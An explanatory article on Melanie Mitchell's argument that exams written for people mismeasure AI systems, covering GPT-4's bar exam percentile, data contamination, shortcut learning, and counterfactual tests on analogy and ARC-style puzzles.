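# Melanie Mitchell on why tests made for people mismeasure AI systems

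## What do exams written for people assume about the test-taker?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies artificial intelligence, cognitive science and complex systems. Since 2023 she has argued that a score on a test written for people means something different when an AI system earns it.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers advertise new models with their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to score and compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are exams that people take. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-4 and published its results on about thirty exams, including the bar exam and a sommelier theory exam. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*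 (2023) that the model had no specific training for any of them.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a lawyer licensing test used by many US states. OpenAI put that at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with around the 10th for the earlier GPT-3.5. On the Graduate Record Exam, which US graduate schools use for admissions, GPT-4 scored in roughly the 99th percentile in verbal reasoning, the 80th in quantitative reasoning and the 54th in writing. On fifteen Advanced Placement tests, which American high-school students take for college credit, it got the top mark of 5 on nine and a 2 on both English tests.

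### Why a pass tells you something about a person

The bar exam has two six-hour halves, one of 200 multiple-choice questions and the other of essays and practical writing tasks. States treat the score as a sign of whether the candidate is fit to practise law. How far that is justified depends on the exam's construct validity, which is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mitchell ties construct validity to prediction: a benchmark for reasoning by analogy is valid to the extent that scores on it predict how well the test-taker reasons by analogy elsewhere.

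An exam score is a reasonably good measure of a human candidate's ability. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that most candidates prepare for the bar exam for weeks to months, and that about one in five still fail on the first attempt. For a person, the practical way to pass is to learn a lot of law and practice applying it.

That inference depends on assumptions that the exam rules don't state. Examiners assume that the candidate has not seen the questions. They assume that nobody can memorize a library, which is the only reason to ban books from an exam. They assume that someone who correctly answers a question about negligence would also get a similar one right. They also assume that people who have the skills the exam tests tend to have the ones it leaves out, like working out what a client has failed to mention. Mitchell addresses that last assumption in *Jagged Intelligence*,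 her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, where she writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in current AI systems.

The bar exam is a rough measure of legal ability even for people. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that it covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. Martínez adds that a model trained on so much legal text is in effect taking the exam with the books open. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and too little on practical skill. If so, the exam's known flaw as a test of lawyers also biases it in the model's favour.

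### What happened to the 90th percentile

OpenAI gave no source for its 90th-percentile figure, and the body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez found that a score of 298 is near the 90th percentile on charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower. Among July candidates, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

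He then estimated that GPT-4 would be in the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates only. Among people who passed, the obvious comparison for a claim about lawyers, it would be in the 45th percentile (48th in the paper's abstract), and in about the 15th on the essay half. These last estimates are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, whose spread he had to infer from published pass rates and score distributions.

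Martínez also re-ran the multiple-choice half and got almost the same accuracy as the original, 75.6% against 75.7%. He was less confident in the essay marks. The original researchers had graded the essays themselves by comparing them with sample good answers from Maryland, without the official rubric or the training that bar graders receive.

The model still passed the bar exam. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports a score of 297, above the 273 required even in Arizona, which has a high threshold. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

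One of his side experiments matters more for Mitchell's argument than the percentile does. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice items right when it was simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given a carefully built prompt with worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. It isn't clear which should count as GPT-4's score, a problem that hardly comes up for human candidates because they all get the same instructions.

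### Mitchell's argument in *Science*

Even a corrected percentile ranks the model among people as though equal scores meant equal ability. Mitchell (2023) refused to make that assumption in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a column for *Science*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind these systems, had said that year that machines smarter than people might be close. Mitchell replied that such claims need extraordinary evidence, and asked whether exam scores could provide it. She gave three reasons for doubt: data contamination, poor robustness, and flawed benchmarks that allow shortcuts.

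Data contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI checked for it with a method it called "substring match". For each exam question, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols, picked three 50-character stretches at random, and searched the training text for them. If any of them appeared, OpenAI marked the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the marked questions and reported the lower score.

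Fifty characters is around ten words, and the match had to be exact, so a reworded question, or one with different names and numbers in the sampled stretches, would count as new. OpenAI admitted that the check could miss near-copies and raise false alarms. Mitchell quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who called the check "superficial and sloppy".

Here is what the check found on a few of the exams.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Questions marked as contaminated | Score without them |
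|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | 0% | 298 / 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 39% | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 / 170 | 35% | 165 / 170 |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | 25% | 169 / 170 |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 1% | 5 / 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 92% | not calculated |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect, and its table seems to support this. GPT-4 even did better on the LSAT once the marked questions were removed. This pattern could mean either that seeing a question in training did not help, or that the check sorted the questions so badly that the supposedly clean set was also full of near-copies. OpenAI's figures cannot show which explanation is right, and outsiders could not examine the training data because the company kept it secret.

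Coding problems offer a way around the secrecy because they have publication dates. GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, so it could have seen older problems but mostly not newer ones. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming competitions. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different points in 2021. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, even though it had no internet access.

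Mitchell relies on this evidence in 2023 and in her 2026 essay. Ten problems on each side of the cutoff is a small sample, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) collected roughly 8,000 Codeforces problems and counted how often each one appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among problems from before the cutoff, the more often a problem appeared there, the more of its test cases GPT-4's code passed. Among later problems, there was no such link. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the seventy-odd puzzles published after the cutoff.

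GPT-4 still did better on easy new Codeforces problems than on hard ones, much as human programmers do. Roberts and colleagues took this as a sign that it wasn't relying on recall alone. They also could not rule out that some unmeasured difference between the old and new problems explained part of the drop in performance.

A later experiment partly addresses that worry. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on programming tasks in four languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, its success rate stayed about the same. If the newer tasks were simply harder, it should have dropped in all four languages. However, the model was poor at OCaml and Haskell to begin with, so its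 success rate had less room to fall.

GPT-4 had memorised coding problems, which made it look better than it was on old ones, but this is weaker evidence about the exams than Mitchell's column suggests, for two reasons. The Codeforces rating that OpenAI published came from recent contests and was below the 5th percentile. Contamination is also hardest to allege for the best-known result, the bar exam. OpenAI's check flagged no bar exam questions, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the exam was probably new, and the ABA Journal reports that GPT-4 was given the July 2022 version, which dates from ten months after its training data ended. Contamination is a greater concern for the exams that OpenAI took from published papers and prep books.

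A weaker form of the worry applies even when the exam questions are new. A model that has never seen a question can piece an answer together from similar ones, which Mitchell calls "approximate retrieval" in her NeurIPS write-up, borrowing the term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about the bar exam, whose questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Human candidates also practice on old papers, but on a smaller scale, and nobody has measured how much of GPT-4's bar exam score that difference accounts for.

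### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is an unintended pattern in the test items that yields right answers without the ability being tested. Mitchell's favourite example is a neural network, reported in a 2018 paper, that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In the training photographs, rulers often lay next to malignant lesions and seldom next to benign ones, presumably because doctors measure lesions that worry them. The ruler predicted the right answer in that set of images, but it would not help with a patient whose doctor had not used one.

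In her other example, which is about language, an AI system matched human performance on a reasoning benchmark, but researchers found that it was relying on keywords. The question writers had unintentionally used the word "not" more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. A system that picked up on this could choose well without following the argument.

To show that a system uses a shortcut, and doesn't just have one available, you need a control experiment, a test designed to rule out another explanation of a success. Ananya describes one in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. If a tree has crashed through a roof and someone needs to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof. "Roof" occurs near "repaired" more often than "tree" does, so a system could answer correctly without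 the common sense that the test's designers thought was required. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model that had in some cases scored above 80% on the original test. RoBERTa still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its success had nothing to do with what the sentences meant.

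These cases show that AI systems sometimes take shortcuts and that a high score can hide them, but not that GPT-4 took any on the bar exam or the GRE. All three involve datasets that researchers assembled to train or test machines, and two of the three systems are much older than GPT-4. Mitchell is arguing from precedent, which seems a fair reason to run control experiments before believing a score but a weak reason to think a particular score is wrong.

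Her last reason concerns robustness, the ability to keep succeeding when a question is changed in ways that should not matter. We assume people have this ability, but Mitchell reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 each failed on her own variant of a question that had previously been answered well.

### What she concludes, and what she does not

Mitchell's conclusion in the column is narrow. She writes that the three problems "make it hard to conclude—from the evidence given" that AI systems match human intelligence or soon will. She also calls GPT-4's results impressive. She claims only that the scores are weak evidence of human-level intelligence, which is compatible with the systems being very capable.

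If a student may have seen the exam paper the night before, you can't conclude much from her A, and you certainly can't conclude that she is ignorant. You would have to test her again. In the NeurIPS write-up, Mitchell says that accuracy alone can understate what a system can do as well as overstate it.

### From ELIZA to the regulator

Mitchell says people give programs tests like the bar exam because of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to something that is not human. Her usual example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist. It worked by filling in sentence templates, but some of the people who typed to it felt that it understood them. Fluent language causes this reaction in nearly everyone, including researchers.

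If the assumptions behind an exam hold only for people, choosing that exam for a program already treats the program as a kind of person. The score then reflects the very impression that measurement was supposed to replace. Mitchell told Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, that a program's result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human." Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Natalie Shapira of Bar-Ilan University say much the same in that article.

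By 2026 Mitchell had extended the argument from researchers to lawmakers. In The Yale Review she writes that giving intelligence tests to AI systems "implicitly accepts, and reinforces" the picture of each system as an individual mind. She contrasts this picture with other scholars' view that a language model is a cultural and social technology, closer to a library, a market or the printing press. Such technologies give people access to what other people have already worked out, and it would make no sense to give them an intelligence test.

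Mitchell argues that how people picture AI has practical consequences. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, and Mitchell points out that this defence would make no sense for a library. Governments that see AI as a tool might regulate its uses as they do medical devices or car designs, while those that see it as an agent that could go rogue will look to harsher measures, such as limits on the computing power developers may use for training.

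This part of her case has less support than the rest. Mitchell lists other sources of the "individual mind" picture, including chatbots that say "I" and the name "artificial intelligence", and she offers no evidence of how much the exams add. The field also has many rival pictures. The Institute for Law & AI's review of AI metaphors, *AI is Like…*, lists brains, aliens and bureaucracies alongside minds. More importantly, a metaphor can be accurate even if it suits a company's lawyers or alarms a regulator. Whether a given AI system behaves like an agent is a factual question, and a bar exam score is poor evidence either way.

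## Do AI systems still succeed when the questions are changed?

In 1904 a German horse named Clever Hans was known as the first animal that could think. He tapped a hoof to answer questions that involved doing arithmetic, reading a clock, recognising playing cards and identifying the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected his trainer of feeding him the answers. But Hans could still perform when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

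The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that Hans was watching for slight changes of expression and stopped tapping when he saw them. Questioners made them without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't hide his own even when he tried.

Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as a lesson for people who test AI. Hans got sums right when asked in the usual way, so to expose him Pfungst needed conditions in which a horse could succeed by adding but not by reading faces. Similarly, people testing a language model can alter a question so that the ability under test still leads to the right answer but memory or a shortcut doesn't.

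### Two quick trials in 2023

Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave ChatGPT the final exam from his operations management course and described it in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (2023). One question asked about the bottleneck at an iron ore factory in Latin America. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, he saw no reason to take points off ChatGPT's answer.

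Mitchell took a question on which ChatGPT had earned an A+ and rewrote it with a different story but the same underlying problem. In her *Science* column, she called ChatGPT's response to the new version incoherent. She also described the trial on a podcast in March 2023 (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*).

In her other trial, Mitchell gave GPT-4 a variant of a physical-reasoning problem that Microsoft researchers had offered as evidence of its general intelligence, and she writes that it "failed badly". The problem was probably their stacking puzzle, which Wollowski (2024) reproduces in the lecture slides *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The task is to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they stay up. For the original puzzle, GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square.

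These trials prove very little. Each is one question put to one model, and a language model's answer can change with the wording or from one attempt to the next. One failure shows that the model can fail, but not how often. The column also gives no results for people on the new versions, and it's easy to make a question harder by accident when rewriting it. One person who later gave GPT-4 Mitchell's version of the Wharton question reported a correct answer every time, though that trial was also informal. Terwiesch's A+ has a similar weakness, since it was a grade for a single answer.

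### What does Sam think is in the bag?

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out whether a child can separate what someone believes from what is true. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside, reads the label. The question is what she believes is in the bag.

GPT-4 correctly answered "chocolate". A researcher gave it 40 tasks of this kind, and it solved nearly all of them. He took this as support for the claim that it had developed a theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's beliefs and motives.

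But a system could also get "chocolate" by repeating the word on the label, without keeping track of what Sam has seen. You might test for this by letting Sam look inside the bag before she reads the label. She then knows it holds popcorn, but a system that repeats the label will still answer "chocolate".

A second team ran controlled experiments on the same tasks and concluded that GPT-4 and other language models were relying on "shallow heuristics". Mitchell presents their study as an example of how to test such claims. It shows that a near-perfect score on the 40 tasks was not enough to establish a theory of mind. However, the study covers the models of 2023 and provides little evidence about those of 2026.

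### Alphabets in the wrong order

Mitchell's own experiments are much more systematic. They began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several types of analogy problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated three of that paper's four tests and then altered the problems.

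One of the tests uses letter-string puzzles, which Mitchell has worked on since the 1980s. If abc changes to abd, what does bcd change to? Most people would say bce, because the last letter moves forward by one. If e and m swap places, so that the alphabet begins a b c d m f g, the answer becomes bcm, because m now comes after d. The rule is the same, but a system that relies on having often seen e follow d will probably still answer bce.

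Lewis and Mitchell made 28 alphabets like this by shuffling 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others out of symbols such as % and &. They used six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a duplicate and sorting a jumbled string. In the harder problems, the solver also had to apply the rule to something less similar, such as numbers or a string in reverse order. They tested 263 people online, giving each person 14 problems. They also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and every prompt spelled out the alphabet in use. They tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best for the models.

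On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet changed, and worst with symbols.

The contrast is weaker on the harder problems because both people and GPT-3 did badly. On problems with one extra complication, people got 36% and GPT-3 got 33%, although GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol alphabets. People's scores also dropped a lot when those problems used symbols. In the NeurIPS write-up, Mitchell says that people solved the variants about as well as the originals, which is true of the easy problems but overstates how well people did on the hard variants.

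Other groups had found much the same thing. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, found that GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem when they shuffled the alphabet or used larger steps between letters. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the usual conditions of a wider range of tasks, including deduction, programming and drawing. GPT-4 and three other models still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but did worse than on the normal ones. The models seem to have some general ability but also rely heavily on habits learned from the usual versions of the tasks, and a score on those versions doesn't measure how much each contributes.

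### Was the problem analogy or counting?

The UCLA psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu disagreed with this reading. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argue that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which takes precise counting, and language models are known to be bad at counting. A model could therefore fail these problems even if it can reason by analogy. Psychologists have the same worry when they test young children, who may fail because they don't follow the instructions.

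To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It often used code without being told to, mostly to look up the positions of letters. It performed about as well as people did, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. The version with code did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet, so its success was not due to having seen the published problems.

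GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, but neither did very well. The paper's error counts imply that GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right. It missed all twenty problems that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although in sixteen of them it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. People often do this too. Webb and colleagues count such answers as errors but regard them as humanlike.

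Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving the puzzles doesn't require counting. You don't have to know that b is the sixth letter of a scrambled alphabet to see which letter comes after it. They had also checked that the models could do this, by giving them each alphabet and asking for the letter before or after a given one. For letters that had moved or had a new neighbour, GPT-4 always got the next letter right and got the previous one right 97% of the time. GPT-3 got the next letter right 82% of the time, and GPT-3.5 got the previous one right 75% of the time.

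GPT-4 could follow the new alphabet, so that wasn't the cause of its trouble with the puzzle. But the check is easier than the puzzle because it involves finding one neighbouring letter at a time, while an analogy takes several such steps and a rule to connect them.

The UCLA experiment also has a problem. The researchers told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code was free to write out its reasoning and usually did. The difference may have come from the code, the chance to reason in writing, or both. I think either explanation weakens the claim that GPT-4 couldn't do these analogies. People also think before they type an answer, so a test that doesn't let the model do so isn't obviously the fairer comparison.

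Mitchell wants to see more of this sort of back-and-forth in AI. Her example from psychology is a 2007 study in which babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helpful scene, and found that babies preferred whichever scene had the bounce. The original study's first author answered with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

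### Moving the gap

I think Lewis and Mitchell's best result comes from digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with one cell left blank for the solver to fill. In the original test the blank was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions. This change requires no extra counting, so the counting objection doesn't apply.

The researchers tested 301 people, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because GPT-3 was no longer available. In a separate variant, they replaced the digits with symbols and left out patterns that depend on numerical order. The table also includes their story test, which asks which of two short stories is the better analogy to a third.

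| Change to the test | People, before | People, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix: blank moved | 72% | 77% | 81% | 48% |
| Matrix: symbols for digits | 72% | 70% | 81% | 79% |
| Stories: right answer second instead of first | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Stories: right answer reworded | 78% | 70% | 86% | 72% |

On the original matrices, GPT-4 scored nine points above people, but with the blank moved, it scored 29 points below them. When asked, it correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about as much as GPT-4's, though it located the blank in only six of the nine positions.

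The models may well have failed because they produce text from left to right, which makes it awkward to fill a gap in the middle. If so, their high scores on the original test depended on where the blank was, and nobody reading those scores would have known that.

Replacing digits with symbols, however, barely lowered the models' performance. If the models had been relying on familiar runs of numbers, their performance should have dropped more.

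The stories are weaker evidence because there were only 18 of them. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The right match is a girl who suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. The wrong match has similar events in a different causal order. The girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring anyway.

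GPT-4 chose correctly all 18 times when the right story came first and 13 times when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the original almost sentence by sentence, so GPT-4 could have chosen it by that resemblance alone. When they rewrote the right story to remove the resemblance, GPT-4's score fell, but so did people's. Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

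### A secret code for eight-year-olds

Adults have decades of practice with puzzles, so Mitchell and colleagues in Amsterdam also tested children. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four language models from 2024. All three groups got five letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, then five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the strange letters were a secret code.

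The invented alphabet began `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. If `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` should change to `~ {`, because the last symbol is replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

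GPT-4o did about as well as adults and far better than children on the Latin alphabet, but it scored nineteen points below the children on the symbols. Judging by the Latin scores alone, one would have wrongly expected GPT-4o to beat the children on both.

The researchers then tried to find out why. In every alphabet, models had no trouble with rules about repeating a symbol, which don't depend on the alphabet's order. They struggled with rules about the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. Llama also did poorly with the symbol alphabet when asked only to name a neighbour, which may explain its failure at the analogies. Claude named neighbours well in all three alphabets but still got worse at the analogies. The answer to the counting dispute may therefore differ between models.

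Some of the gap may come from how the researchers marked the answers. If ab changes to ac, then gh can become gi, but it can also become gc if you take the rule to be "replace the last letter with c". People never gave this literal answer. Models gave it between 5% and 21% of the time, and the researchers marked it wrong, though they acknowledged that it could count as correct. If you accept literal answers, GPT-4o's overall score rises from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%. Its decline across the alphabets might also disappear, depending on which alphabets those answers came from.

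The models were also limited to ten tokens (word fragments) per answer, so they couldn't write out intermediate steps. But they had one advantage over the people, a worked example in the instructions. All the children came from one Dutch Montessori school.

### Kiwis, and whether the gap has narrowed

Mitchell also gives an example from primary-school arithmetic. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Subtracting them gives the wrong answer, 185.

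Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to problems from a widely used mathematics benchmark. In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell reports that in 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. She gives no figures for people, some of whom would surely also subtract the five. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that irrelevant details made the models less accurate, but not whether such details affect models more than schoolchildren.

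Mitchell writes in the same essay that the "puzzling, unhumanlike failures" of these systems have not gone away as the systems have improved. Some people who build them agree. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The letter-string experiments don't show whether that is still true in late 2026. They used models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason step by step. But the larger models in the Amsterdam experiment did markedly better on symbols than the smaller ones, and the UCLA experiment suggests that GPT-4 could already match people on shuffled alphabets when it could write out its reasoning and run code. Current models routinely do both, so I expect the gap on these puzzles has narrowed a great deal and perhaps closed.

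A good score on Lewis and Mitchell's problems today would still need careful interpretation, because they put the problems and data online, where developers can collect them for training. Anyone who repeats the experiment now should first shuffle a new alphabet.

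## Does a correct answer show that the system understood the problem?

A 2022 survey asked language technology researchers whether a model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense." Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so someone could agree and still think no model at the time understood anything.

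Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (published in PNAS in 2023), use the survey to show how evenly the field was divided. One camp cited large language models' fluent writing and high benchmark scores as evidence that they already understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other camp replied that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

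Mitchell and Krakauer write that people understand through concepts, which are mental models of things, situations, and causes and effects. People can form concepts from little data and use them to predict what would happen if something were different. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast this with a language model, which learns correlations between words from billions of examples. With enough correlations, it might ace any test without having the concepts.

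They don't conclude that the models understand nothing. They ask whether correlations on that scale should still be called shortcuts if they can do everything that concepts do. They suggest there may be several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. Statistical models would do best where much knowledge has been recorded, and human understanding where data is scarce but the causes are clear.

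A system trained on correlations might still form concepts if they help it predict, a possibility Mitchell and Krakauer leave open. A score can't show whether it has, since a system can reach the right answer through either correlations or concepts. Mitchell's group therefore began asking models to explain their answers as well.

### The colour in the middle

They used puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to reduce a strip of coloured cells to a single cell that has the colour of the strip's middle cell.

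Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as what an object is, how to count a few things and what being inside something means. In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85% of a private set of puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 88% on a different set when run at high effort.

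*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reach such scores. The researchers gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 items of ConceptARC, a simpler collection that Mitchell and others had built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. For comparison, they used answers people had given in an earlier study.

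The models got the grids as text, with a number for each colour, such as 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but Claude's rule for the strip puzzle was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer.

Suppose a new strip runs blue, red, green. The middle colour is red. Claude's rule also gives red, because each number appears once and red's number, 2, is the second smallest. Swapping the first two cells gives red, blue, green. The middle colour is now blue, but Claude's rule still gives red.

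According to Mitchell's summary in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, when the grid was right, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. In the paper's more detailed figures, o3 and Gemini did not state the intended rule for about 27% of their correct grids, Claude for 19% and people for 7%.

The 90% figure for people is uncertain because it excludes about 19% of their correct grids, for which the rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, they would have missed the intended rule about as often as o3 did. That is unlikely, since many of them probably just didn't bother to explain themselves, but the true gap between people and o3 could be a good deal smaller than the reported one.

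People saw the problems as pictures, so they had no numbers to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same tricks on text. Beger and colleagues answer that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction, and that what people would do with the numbers doesn't matter for that purpose.

A model's stated rule may also not be the one it used. The team found that the rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases. A match is good evidence that the model used the rule when the grid is wrong in just the way the rule predicts, but much weaker evidence when the grid is right, because the intended rule predicts the same grid. When the team ran 48 of the items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. Claude might therefore have given the intended rule for the strip, instead of its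 odd one, on another run.

### When the score is too low

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a given task, from competence, the ability that the task may hide or exaggerate. Jean Piaget noticed that young babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know but forget to search, or can't yet coordinate the movements.

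Something similar happened when Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers. The table shows the results with medium reasoning effort and access to the Python programming language.

| | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

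People got 73% of the grids right from images, so o3 looks slightly better than people on text and far worse on images. Neither comparison reliably shows how well it understood the rules. On text, it often got the right grid without stating the intended rule. On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They had trouble reading the images and often misjudged how many cells a grid had. Gemini rarely produced the right grid from images but stated the intended rule four times as often, so its accuracy understates how often it found the rule.

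Requiring a particular answer format can also understate a system's ability. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text, but 72.5% if you also count correct grids in the wrong format.

### Five uses of one rule

If you understand a rule, you can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Marina Mancoridis and colleagues coined for success on a benchmark that hides a failure to grasp the concept. For each ARC puzzle, a model had to do five things, each in a fresh session:

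- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on 400 public puzzles. In the standard format, the models solved between 63% and 89% of them. They passed all five tasks on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, with each model's rate 25 to 52 percentage points below its standard score. Kimi had the lowest standard score, but it passed all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude. On 50 new puzzles handwritten by the team, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time, and the lowest rate was 1%.

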